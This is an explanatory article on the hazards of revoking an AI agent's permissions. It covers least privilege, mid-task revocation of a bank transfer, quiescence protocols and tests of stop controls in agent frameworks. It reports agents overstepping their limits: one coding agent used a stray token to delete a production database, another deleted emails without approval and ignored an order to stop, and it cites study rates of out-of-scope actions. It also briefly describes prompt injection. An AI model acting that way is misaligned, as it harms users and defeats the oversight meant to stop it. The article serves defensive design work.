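# When taking permissions away from an AI agent creates new hazards

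## What it means to take authority away from an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or machines, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Companies now connect agents to customer records, databases, code repositories and financial software, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), and each connection gives the agent some power over those systems. Withdrawal of authority means taking back some or all of that power, by narrowing it, pausing it or shutting the agent down. Withdrawal limits the damage an agent can do, so security specialists mostly treat it as the safe option. But if an agent loses access in the middle of a job, the job may be left half done with nobody in a position to finish it.

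### What an agent's authority consists of

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six government cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the parts of an agent. The central part is an AI model, usually a large language model, which interprets the situation and picks the next action. The agent also has tools (programs it can call), outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine. Software called the harness turns each of the model's choices into a request to another program and feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Designers intend agents to run without continuous human attention, and some agents start other agents to handle parts of a job.

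A tool alone lets an agent do little, because the database or bank it connects to checks who is asking and what that party may do. A permission is one unit of authority, such as the right to write to a database or apply a vehicle's brakes. A credential is the key, password or token an agent uses to prove to a service that it holds a permission. Anyone with a copy of a credential can usually use it, and the six agencies warn that thieves benefit when organisations leave credentials unchanged or share them among several agents. NIST, the US standards institute, says sharing credentials also destroys accountability, because a service cannot tell a person from an agent that uses the same password.

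Authority is everything an agent is able and permitted to do at a given moment. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) similarly distinguish a permission, which covers one specific operation, from authority, which covers the full range of resources and effects open to the agent. They also distinguish tools from authority, because a list of tools shows what an agent is able to invoke but not what it is permitted to invoke.

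The statement that an agent "may" do something can mean that its credential permits the action or that the user asked for it. A bank's computer checks the credential, so it will allow an action that nobody requested if the agent holds a valid credential for it. Withdrawing authority changes what services accept, whatever the agent's instructions were.

Suppose an agent in a company's finance department has to move 10,000 euros from account A to account B. It makes three calls: a debit from A, a credit to B, and a log entry for the transfer. Its credential gives it authority over 50,000 euros, which is 40,000 more than the task requires. Within one bank, software normally bundles a debit and a credit so that neither takes effect without the other. Here the accounts are in separate systems, so the agent has to make the calls one by one, as is common when a task runs across several services.

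### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. For the transfer, an agent would be allowed only to debit A once by 10,000 euros, credit B with the same sum and add one line to the log, and these permissions would expire when the task ends. The six agencies say that strict adherence to the rule is critical because an agent's permissions directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

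An incident at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, shows what the rule guards against. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing dates it to 24 April 2026. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its systems. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) reports that the agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token only to add and remove web domains. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete live data (quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*). Within nine seconds, the agent had deleted the production database, which customers depended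 on.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, largely matches. The token had account-wide scope, the broadest that Railway issues, and so gave the agent "more access than the work required". Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but had not made it obvious which to pick. It recovered the data and now delays every deletion by 48 hours, a safeguard that previously applied in its web dashboard but not to requests from programs. The agent did not need to be able to delete volumes, and the same request would have failed with a token that covered only domain names.

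A written instruction would have been a weaker safeguard. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, and ran each task with four models, in three harnesses, at two levels of reasoning effort. They left the out-of-bounds action technically possible, so that only the scope of the user's request ruled it out. Agents took the action in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent in the best configuration to 26.6 per cent in the worst, and extra reasoning effort made almost no difference. Because the tasks are based on known failures, the overall rate is probably too high an estimate for ordinary office work. Still, an agent with more authority than its task requires will sometimes use it, even when no attacker is involved.

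The risk of attack strengthens the case for limiting an agent's permissions. Hidden text in the emails and web pages an agent reads can contain instructions that the model then follows, a technique known as prompt injection. The six agencies also describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow inherits all of that access and can then alter contracts and approve payments under an identity that other systems trust. Narrow permissions limit what such an attacker can access, even when nobody notices the intrusion.

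Agents end up with too much authority. Microsoft guidance from July 2026 describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and then grants it broader access than intended and never revisits the decision. Silverlock, of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, writes in *The Agent Access Model* that the people who set policies may grant too much access simply to avoid support tickets.

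A harder problem is that the permissions a task needs depend on how the agent does it. Zhou and Zhang write A(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires and G for the permissions that the agent currently holds. An agent should look for a plan that is good enough for its goal and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that the plan requires only permissions the agent already has. Their example is a report that an agent can prepare either by processing approved records locally or by sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it asks for, so an administrator who trims permissions to fit whichever plan the agent proposes will miss that the task can be done without the extra ones.

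### The forms of withdrawal

The mildest way to take authority away from an agent is to grant it less before work starts. In Silverlock's design, an administrator approves a template for each kind of task. When a task begins, the system cuts the template down to what both the person behind the task and the agent service may do, then applies the data owner's rules. The agent's permissions can never exceed these limits during the task, and its credential expires by the time the task ends.

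A rate limit leaves every permission in place but slows its use. The six agencies recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones. An approval gate makes an action wait until a person allows it. The agencies want gates where an error would do the most damage, such as system resets or the deletion of critical records, and they want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need one.

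A pause suspends an agent's work but leaves its permissions and memory in place so that it can resume later. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval before acting. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that it started deleting emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to the computer hosting it. Her message only added text to the model's input and left the agent's access to her mail unchanged. A dependable pause has to act on the harness, outside the model. Interruptibility is the wider property that people can stop or redirect an agent, and that the agent neither seeks nor avoids this. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety, includes a principle on it.

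Revocation makes a permission or credential invalid while the agent may still be working. It can be partial. For example, Silverlock proposes the Trust Ratchet, which removes chosen powers, such as sending anything to outside addresses, once an agent touches protected data. The system holds the data back until every checkpoint has confirmed the new rules, and the harness cancels older work or lets it run out. The agent does not regain those powers during that task. The six agencies also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

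Termination ends the agent's process, the running program. In one respect it is less final than revocation, because the agent's credential can remain valid after the program ends, and a copy of that credential will still open the account. Microsoft therefore asks for a fast shutdown mechanism "that actually invalidates credentials and tokens". Withdrawing the whole model goes further than termination, because it takes the underlying AI out of service for everyone who builds on it, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026.

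For the agent with the bank transfer, the seven forms come to this:

| Form of withdrawal | Effect on the transfer agent |
| --- | --- |
| Narrower grant | It starts with authority over 10,000 euros and two accounts; the other 40,000 never comes into play. |
| Rate limit | The bank accepts at most 10,000 euros of debits an hour, so a runaway agent needs five hourly allowances to spend all 50,000. |
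| Approval gate | The debit waits until someone in the finance department allows it. |
| Pause | The agent makes no further calls for now and keeps its credential. |
| Revocation | The agent still runs and may attempt its next call, but the bank refuses it. |
| Termination | The program ends; the credential works until someone cancels it or it expires. |
| Withdrawal of the model | This agent stops, and so does every other agent on the same model, at whatever point each has reached. |

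The measures are ordered by how much authority the agent loses, which is a poor guide to how much can go wrong. For example, an approval gate before a transfer's debit is a mild measure, but if the gate comes between the debit and the credit, money that has already left account A isn't credited until someone approves it.

### Narrowing before work starts and narrowing during work

If the company removes the spare 40,000 euros of authority before the agent starts, there is no task to interrupt. If the new grant is too tight, the agent will often fail at its first call, and someone can widen the grant and start again. But a grant that covers the debit and accidentally omits the credit will let the agent begin and then block it. Silverlock notes that a permission an agent has not used in many successful runs may cover a rare recovery path, so an administrator who removes permissions based on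 usage statistics can cause a failure that appears months later, in the middle of a task.

Once the agent has started work, the effect of a revocation depends on its timing. If the company revokes the agent's authority before the debit, no transfer takes place. If it does so a few seconds later, between the debit and the credit, A is short 10,000 euros, B has received nothing, and the agent can no longer correct the problem. The company may have wanted to remove only the agent's authority over the 40,000 euros that the task never needed, but a single credential covered all 50,000, so cancelling it removes the agent's authority over all of it. Broad credentials therefore give the agent too much authority to begin with and make it hard to take back only the excess.

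According to Zhou and Zhang, the effect of revoking an agent's authority depends on how far an operation has progressed. Revoking access to a data source blocks future reads but does not affect copies the agent has already made. Cancelling the agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted; stopping that request requires the cooperation of the service carrying it out. Revocation also cannot recall information that has reached its recipient. A request that timed out is especially awkward, because revocation prevents a second attempt but does not show whether the first one went through.

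Current guidance includes both well-timed and arbitrary cuts during work. The six agencies advise organisations to revoke elevated rights as soon as a sub-task finishes, when the agent has no further use for them. They also advise restricting an agent automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. That restriction can interrupt work at any point, including between a debit and a credit, even though the reason for cutting may be strong at that moment. Microsoft advises teams to practise disabling an agent's identity and replacing its credentials. It also advises them to practise rollback, which returns a system to a recorded earlier state, and compensating actions, which offset a step that nobody can erase, as a refund offsets a payment.

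## The argument that less authority is always safer

Cutting the transfer agent's credential between the debit and the credit leaves account A short, yet most security advice would still count the cut as a gain in safety. That advice rests on an argument with five premises, which in its strongest form runs as follows:

1. An agent does harm only by acting under a permission.
2. Removing a permission removes possible actions and adds none.
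3. When the agent does not act, matters get no worse.
4. Work that the agent no longer does can either go undone without harm or pass to someone at least as able.
5. The agent's remaining behaviour does not change.

The argument assumes that an agent can cause harm only through permitted actions, and that removing permissions eliminates some of those actions without adding others or changing the rest of the agent's behaviour. Under these assumptions, the agent can't do more harm than before. If nothing gets worse while its work is interrupted, and other people take over the work that matters, no new harm appears elsewhere. Removing permissions could then mean losing some useful work, but it couldn't reduce safety.

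Current work on agents relies on several of these premises. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes least privilege its first principle, to limit the impact of compromised or misbehaving agents. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it lacks, however well it reasons or evades oversight, which combines premises 1 and 2. In its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate calls it "fail-safe" for an agent to stop and pass uncertain cases to human reviewers. This assumes that stopping is harmless and that the reviewers can cope (premises 3 and 4), although the agency also asks for designs that keep some functions running when others fail.

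*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes stricter rules for high-risk work. A failed or unknown mandatory check blocks the action, and if no qualified reviewer is available in time, the agent must defer or stop. The paper defines deferring as holding a safe state, a condition in which a system can be left uncontrolled without harm resulting. The design names a person responsible for that fallback, but it still depends on a safe state existing.

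### The worst case cannot get worse

Write S for the set of courses of action open to an agent, with doing nothing among them, and h(a) for the total harm that follows if the agent takes course a. A withdrawal leaves a smaller set S′ ⊆ S. Then

max h(a) over S′ ≤ max h(a) over S,

because the worst course in S′ was already in S. The inequality holds whatever the agent's motives are, so it puts a ceiling on what even a hostile agent can do. Detection offers no such ceiling. As Noyan points out, an attacker needs only one phrasing that a monitor misses, whereas a credential the agent doesn't have stays out of reach under every phrasing.

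Agents also overreach when they choose tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than the task needed in more than 30 per cent of cases. Noyan estimated how much exposure tighter permissions remove, using 600 office tasks in an invented company and 15 permissions weighted by severity. Compared with granting everything, limits based on an employee's department removed 27.9 per cent of the weighted permissions. Adding a small language model that reads each task description and predicts which permissions the task needs raised the reduction to 84.4 per cent.

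The ceiling is only as accurate as the administrator's list of what the agent can bring about. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot open sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. It also describes permissions that look harmless individually but create a risk in combination. An administrator who reviews permissions one at a time will set the ceiling too low. The inequality is also guaranteed only if nothing else changes when permissions are cut. If a frustrated employee responds to the cut by pasting a personal password into the agent's instructions, the set of things the agent can bring about grows again.

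### The best case cannot get better

The same reasoning applied to the least harmful course gives

min h(a) over S′ ≥ min h(a) over S.

If removing a permission takes away the least harmful option, even an agent that does everything right may have to cause more harm than before. For example, removing an agent's permission to brake a vehicle doesn't change the worst case, because a hostile agent could already have refused to brake. But an agent that works correctly can no longer brake to prevent a collision.

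If all of an agent's permissions are revoked, it can only do nothing, so the greatest and least possible harm are both the harm that results from its inaction. Only premise 3 guarantees that inaction adds no harm.

Measures of security tend to reflect the first inequality but not the second. Noyan's percentage counts every permission removed, including those a task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100. Noyan acknowledges this and reports the errors separately. The small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 per cent of the 100 test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given the same job, did so in 11 per cent, but it granted an unnecessary permission in 42 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the small model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and have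 a precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions.

Noyan nevertheless favours leaning towards denial for high-risk permissions, because wrongly withholding a permission gives an attacker nothing. That reasoning holds for the greatest harm, but a task that starts and then lacks its last permission can do damage without any attacker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sensibly calls for evaluators to count false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. A grant can also be too wide and too narrow at once. Zabolotnii concludes that authority is "not a scalar dial", citing a study in which leading models left out necessary permissions and included unused or sensitive ones when inferring what a task needed.

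### The transfer after the debit

Suppose an alarm goes off after the debit of 10,000 euros and before the credit, and the company must decide whether to revoke the agent's credential. If the company leaves it in place, a compromised agent could send the 10,000 to a thief and debit the remaining 40,000 as well, for a loss of 50,000. A sound agent would finish the transfer, and the company would lose nothing. If the company revokes the credential, the 10,000 stays debited but not credited, whether or not the agent is compromised.

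Before the cut, then, the possible harm runs from 0 to 50,000 euros. After it, the harm is 10,000 for certain. If p is the probability that the agent is compromised, leaving the credential in place costs 50,000p on average and cutting it costs 10,000. The cut is better only when

50,000p > 10,000, or p > 0.2.

More generally, the threshold is C/L, where C is the cost of cutting and L is the loss if a compromised agent keeps its authority. It moves a long way with the circumstances:

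| Situation | L (euros) | C (euros) | Cut is better when p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the debit, as above | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 |
| The credential covers 1,000,000 euros | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Staff can recover the stranded money for 200 euros | 50,000 | 200 | 0.004 |
| The stranded money is lost and B charges a 20,000 euro penalty | 50,000 | 30,000 | 0.6 |
| The credential covers this transfer only | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 (never) |
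| Before the debit | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

Before the debit, no money can be stranded, so even the slightest suspicion justifies revoking the agent's access. The broad credential also strengthens the case for revoking access, because a thief could take more with it. If the credential covers only this one transfer, revoking it midway gains nothing in this model, because that strands as much money as a thief could take.

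An alarm may not raise p, the probability of compromise, above 0.2. Suppose that one run in a thousand involves a compromised agent, and that the alarm catches 90 per cent of those runs but also goes off in 1 per cent of uncompromised runs. When it goes off, the probability of compromise is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8 per cent. Automatically cutting permissions in response would be a mistake if the 10,000 euros cannot be recovered, but clearly right if staff can recover the money for 200 euros. The right response therefore depends heavily on how easily someone else can finish or reverse the job, which a security team looking only at the alarm may not know.

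This crude model treats a one-in-five chance of losing 50,000 euros as no worse than a certain loss of 10,000, but a firm that the larger loss would bankrupt has good reason to cut access at a lower threshold. The model also makes leaving the credential in place look better than it is by assuming that a sound agent never errs. However, it favours cutting by assuming that a cut works at once. If a compromised agent can take half of the remaining 40,000 before the cut takes effect, cutting costs 10,000 + 20,000p and the threshold rises to one third.

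The largest omission is a third choice, revoking the right to debit but leaving the right to credit. A sound agent could then finish the transfer, and a compromised one could misdirect only the 10,000 already in transit. The expected loss is 10,000p, which for any p between 0 and 1 is lower than the expected loss from either leaving all permissions in place or revoking them all. The single broad credential makes this choice impossible.

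### Doing nothing as a baseline

Researchers on side effects met the trouble with premise 3 years ago, in a different setting. They study agents that learn by maximising a numerical reward, and such an agent may break a vase if the reward does not mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline state:

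reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state),

where β sets how heavily side effects count. The difficulty is choosing the baseline. If it is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any lasting change, including changes that other people want. In one of their simulations, the agent removes a sushi dish from a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it.

An inaction baseline, the state that would have come about if the agent had never acted, solves that problem and creates another. An agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. It then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent and an intact one counts as a deviation. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Their penalty for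 action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ measures how well the agent could still pursue the i-th of a set of other goals, and ∅ is doing nothing. Put ∅ in place of a, and every term is zero, whatever the state. The zero comes from the subtraction, so it is no evidence that doing nothing is safe.

Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as the agent being turned off for that step, so their examples apply directly to withdrawing authority. They note that if an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the default outcome is a crash. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) add the case of an agent that takes over a moving car, where inaction is dangerous from the start. They accept that doing nothing is safe for many agents, such as a cleaning robot, but say that designing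 safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control is an open problem.

The closest match to the half-made transfer comes from Krakovna's 2020 post on the choice of baseline. An agent accelerates a car along a straight road toward a red light and a pedestrian, and the car then keeps its speed by default. Doing nothing was harmless before the agent accelerated, but now it kills someone. The debit likewise makes inaction harmful, although far less is at stake. Krakovna also describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and then has to close it to keep strangers out, so an agent sometimes needs to act to undo its own earlier step.

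None of this refutes the use of the baseline for measurement. Krakovna explains in the discussion under the post that it represents what happens by default, not what should happen, and that it helps avoid blaming the agent for effects that have other causes. The mistake is to treat the default as a safe fallback. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already warned that an inaction baseline is problematic when the default outcome is undesirable. A recent safety guarantee still assumes a safe fallback. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proves a limit on an agent's long-run rate of harm, provided that a designated fallback action, such as doing nothing or deferring, causes zero loss in every state. The paper concedes that such an action is hard to specify in some domains.

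Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline depends on an assumption about the world. For the stepwise baseline, the assumption is that people and processes keep readjusting to what the agent does. In the case of the stranded 10,000 euros, a colleague would have to notice the missing credit and have the access to make it. This is premise 4, which a company can check before it cuts the agent's permissions.

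### Which premise each hazard attacks

| Hazard | Premise attacked | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work left half finished | 3: inaction makes nothing worse | After the debit, waiting keeps the money out of both accounts. |
| Undo steps that can no longer run | 4: others can take over | The reversal may need the permission that the company has just revoked. |
| Loss of a protective power | 3 and 4 | The threat continues, and perhaps nobody else can stop it. |
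| Too many approval requests | 4 | An overloaded reviewer may judge an action worse than the agent would. |
| A worse route when one closes | 5: other behaviour stays the same | The agent still pursues its goal with the permissions it has left. |
| Stops that cause harm | 3 | A car on a motorway has no driver once the agent stops. |

Premise 1 needs a qualification about time. Revoking authority doesn't recall requests the agent has already submitted, so revocation alone can't guarantee quiescence, the state in which the withdrawn authority can have no further effects anywhere.

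Premise 2 is the strongest, and it is easy to confuse with premise 5. The PocketOS agent could have used the stray token at any time, so the credential mismatch gave it no new power and only changed what it did with the power it already had. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift. When they made protective steps such as backups fail, agents carried on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the faults were random.

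## Actions left half finished when access ends

Revocation stops the transfer agent's debit, credit or log entry only if it comes before that call's commit point, the moment after which the action takes effect and nobody can simply drop it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places this point where a tool can no longer take the action back by itself, such as when it hands an email over for delivery or sends the request that captures a payment. Everything earlier is preparation, and revoking access during preparation leaves nothing to clean up.

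Services check credentials at different moments relative to the commit point. One bank may check only when a request arrives, before placing it in a queue. Another may check again just before it changes the balance. If the company revokes the agent's credential while a payment request is in the queue, the first bank still makes the payment and the second refuses it.

### The same revocation at three moments

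Revoking the agent's access before the debit leaves both balances unchanged, and a clerk can start again. If access ends between the debit and the credit, the 10,000 euros has left one account without reaching the other. The company can still tell where the transfer stopped, because the debit was confirmed and the credit was refused, so anyone with the right access can finish it.

The hardest case is a revocation while the credit request is in transit. The agent has sent the request and has no answer. Perhaps the network lost it, or B's bank refused it, or B's bank made the payment and the reply went missing. All of these look the same to the company. A clerk with a fresh credential can send the credit again or leave it alone, and B ends up with one of these sums:

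| | First credit took effect | First credit did not take effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk sends it again | 20,000 euros | 10,000 euros |
| Clerk leaves it alone | 10,000 euros | 0 euros |

If q is the probability that the first credit took effect, then on average sending it again overpays B by 10,000q, and not sending it again underpays B by 10,000(1 − q). If both errors are equally bad, the clerk should retry when q is below one half, but this rule is little better than guessing.

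If a request is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, the clerk can always retry it without guessing whether the first attempt worked. "Add 10,000 to B" is not idempotent, but a bank can make it so by having the sender attach an identifier to each credit. The bank stores the identifier with the result, and if a second request has the same identifier, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money. The 20,000 in the table would then be 10,000.

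Revocation interferes with this remedy, because the agent needs a valid credential to retry. Zhou and Zhang add that a service may suppress duplicates without reporting whether the original request completed. Somebody then has to query the service or find a record of the outcome, and the agent can't do either if the revoked credential also covered reading the account. They advise keeping a record of the request, the authorisation the agent used and the fact that the outcome is unknown, until someone establishes what happened. The company also has to decide what to do with the 10,000 euros of spending allowance. Releasing it could permit a second payment, and holding it indefinitely could block useful work.

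### Agents that re-plan after a timeout

A conventional program retries by sending the same request with the same identifier. An agent may instead replan after a timeout. Zhou and Zhang point out that it may change the arguments, split the request or switch to another tool, and the new attempt then no longer carries the old identifier. The transfer agent might send two credits of 5,000 euros, each with its own identifier, so B's bank would not detect a duplicate. If the original credit did go through, B receives 20,000 euros even though the duplicate check worked as designed.

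A shared spending limit helps because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the two attempts as the same operation. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which delegates the purchase to two other agents and allows each to buy one. Each obeys its own limit, but together they buy two items. Zhou and Zhang propose checking the task's total limit and reserving part of it in one indivisible step before each purchase. In the transfer, the first credit would reserve all 10,000 euros, so the two smaller credits would be blocked while the outcome of the first was unknown.

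The reservation works only if every route to the payment uses the same record. If the agent switches to a payment service that keeps no such record, B can still be paid twice. Some services can cancel a submitted request, detect duplicates and report outcomes, but others can do only some of these, and Zhou and Zhang consider recovery across such a mix an open problem. They base their argument on how agents work and give no figure for how often re-planning causes a double payment.

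### Stopping too much and too little

Revoking an AI agent's credential blocks any step that still has to pass a credential check, even if that step ought to finish. Steps that have already passed their last check go ahead, even if the company wants to stop them. Suppose an agent is transferring money by debiting one account and then crediting another, and has also scheduled a separate debit of 20,000 euros for midnight. The bank checked the credential for the midnight debit when it accepted the order. If the company revokes the credential after the first debit but before the matching credit, the credit fails, leaving the transfer incomplete, and the midnight debit still goes ahead.

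*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) focuses on queued messages, scheduled jobs, delegated credentials and reservations, which can all carry authority after the agent that created them has stopped. In the paper's counterexample, a remote worker (a program that does jobs for others) holds authority from two independent grants. Before the shutdown, work under the first grant places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the token that started the work and sees the local process exit.

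All three observations are accurate, but the work can still take effect. The queue accepted the message before the shutdown, so the worker can pick it up and complete the reservation, for example by turning it into a purchase. Deleting the worker would prevent this but would also destroy legitimate work under the second grant. Leaving the worker running would let a job that began under the withdrawn grant continue because the worker holds another one.

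### Quiescence and fences

Zhu and Wang define quiescence as the state in which withdrawn authority has no further effect. They define it for one grant at a time, so other work may continue. Quiescence depends on fences, which are checks at the receiving service that block any action that relies on withdrawn authority.

In their protocol, a central ledger first retires the grant, which prevents anyone from issuing new authority under it. The services that accept the agent's actions may not know this yet. Each one installs its own fence when it learns of the withdrawal. Write c for the withdrawal in the ledger, bₚ for the installation of the fence at service p, and k for any action that p accepts under the old grant and that was still open at the withdrawal or came later. Quiescence requires

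c ≺ bₚ and k ≺ bₚ,

where ≺ means "comes before". The service's own log settles the order of k and bₚ, so nobody has to compare clocks across companies. The definition does not require k ≺ c. A request can arrive after the withdrawal and before the fence, and the service may accept it, but must then issue a receipt showing that it did so before the fence.

Fences at every service still miss messages in transit between services. One provider can report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and the receiving provider can report an empty inbox just before the message arrives. Both reports are accurate even though a job is still active in transit. The protocol therefore gives each handover a unique token and matches each message sent with exactly one final acknowledgement.

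If one of two grants behind a job ends, the shared worker may continue the job only if the remaining grant is enough on its own. The system must make a new authorisation decision and switch the job to that grant in one indivisible step, without widening what the job may do. A job that needs both grants loses its authority when either one ends.

A checker then returns one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent*: every required fence is in place, and the evidence accounts for all work under the old grant.
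- *Not quiescent*: the evidence shows something still live, such as an open job or an unacknowledged message.
- *Indeterminate*: nothing live has come to light, but evidence is missing or contradictory.

A timeout never turns either of the last two into the first. If a service has no fence and no way to list its pending work, the checker can't do better than "indeterminate", because a situation with a late payment can look the same from outside as one without.

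A verdict of "quiescent" doesn't mean that the transfer is complete. If the fence takes effect after the debit but before the credit arrives, the bank refuses the credit. The evidence then accounts for everything, but 10,000 euros are missing from both accounts. Zhu and Wang don't certify that the business task was completed or that earlier effects were reversed. A fence that stops old work from continuing can therefore also stop necessary work.

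Zhu and Wang tested the effect of a fence separately from that of a cancellation. A worker process scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then tried to carry out the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the receiving side accepted the late action in both cases tested. When the ledger had also retired the grant but there was no fence, it accepted the action in the one case tested. With both the retirement and a fence, it refused the action in both cases tested, and in two further cases involving a restart and a process with outdated information. All 17 cases in the suite ended as they had specified in advance. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately falsified records.

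The suite shows that the mechanism works as designed, but it can't show how well real services would support it. It ran on a local ledger with harmless records in place of payments and made no network requests. Names such as "queue" and "credential issuer" stood for types of service. Zhu and Wang compared the protocol with two alternatives, token revocation and process exit, only by argument and not by measurement. Their proof also assumes a complete list of the services, channels and routes through which the old authority could act. A company that has lost track of one scheduled job doesn't have a complete list. The verdict may also never arrive if a service stays unreachable.

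### What stop controls do in agent frameworks

Most developers build agents on a framework, a software library that runs the model's tool calls and has controls to pause, cancel or time out a run. These controls act on the agent's program but leave its credentials valid. Khan tested them in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

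The tests used no AI model. Khan wrote a minimal program for each control, logged each action at its commit point and decided beforehand what would count as a violation. In the cancellation test, for example, an action was a violation if it took effect after the caller had seen the run stop. Each result was the same in at least three independent environments.

| Control | Violation found | No violation |
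| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause for approval, with another action in the same step | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI | None |
| Resume after approval | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Cancel, with the tool on a separate thread | LangGraph, LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrewAI | None |
| Cancel, with an asynchronous tool | LangGraph.js | LangGraph, Microsoft, OpenAI |
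| Timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft | LlamaIndex, OpenAI, CrewAI |

If a framework is missing from a row, either it had no comparable control or Khan didn't test it. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to violate. Its timeout result is less reassuring than it looks in the table, because CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had taken effect. OpenAI's framework sensibly avoids this problem because it doesn't allow its timeout on a tool that it could not interrupt.

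The cancellation result recreates the clerk's dilemma. The company cancels the run and the screen confirms it, but the credit goes through a moment later. A clerk who trusts the screen pays B again. The resume result produces a duplicate without any human error. LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so an action that came before the approval request in that step happens twice.

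The approval pause fails because it holds only its own branch of the work. Suppose that in one step the transfer agent requests the credit, which needs approval, and an email telling B's owner that the money has arrived, which does not. The email goes out while the reviewer is still deciding. If the reviewer rejects the credit, B's owner has confirmation of a payment that will not come. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions that shared a step with the pause ran during it. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps or the 363 actions that depended on the approval ran during the pause.

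Khan then connected live models to the unmodified LangGraph runtime and counted how often an action that should have waited took effect during the pause. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. Each model had 300 runs, and the counts were 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. The framework let the action through every time a model proposed the risky combination, so the counts differed only because some models proposed it more often than others.

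These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because Khan chose three tasks that tend to produce the combination, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Across a broader set of ten tasks, GPT-4o proposed the combination in 14 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent. On τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks, the models usually made changes one at a time. But when Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each had two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it issued both steps together in all 500 runs. The framework results are more robust than any of these figures because they don't depend on a model.

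Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every consequential action must pass through before it affects the outside world. It holds actions during a pause, refuses them after a cancellation and recognises repeats. With SoundGate, no action went through early in any of the 1,200 runs. SoundGate works only if no tool can bypass it. It also doesn't make a multi-step operation all-or-nothing, so it can refuse a credit after the matching debit has gone through.

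### Reported incidents

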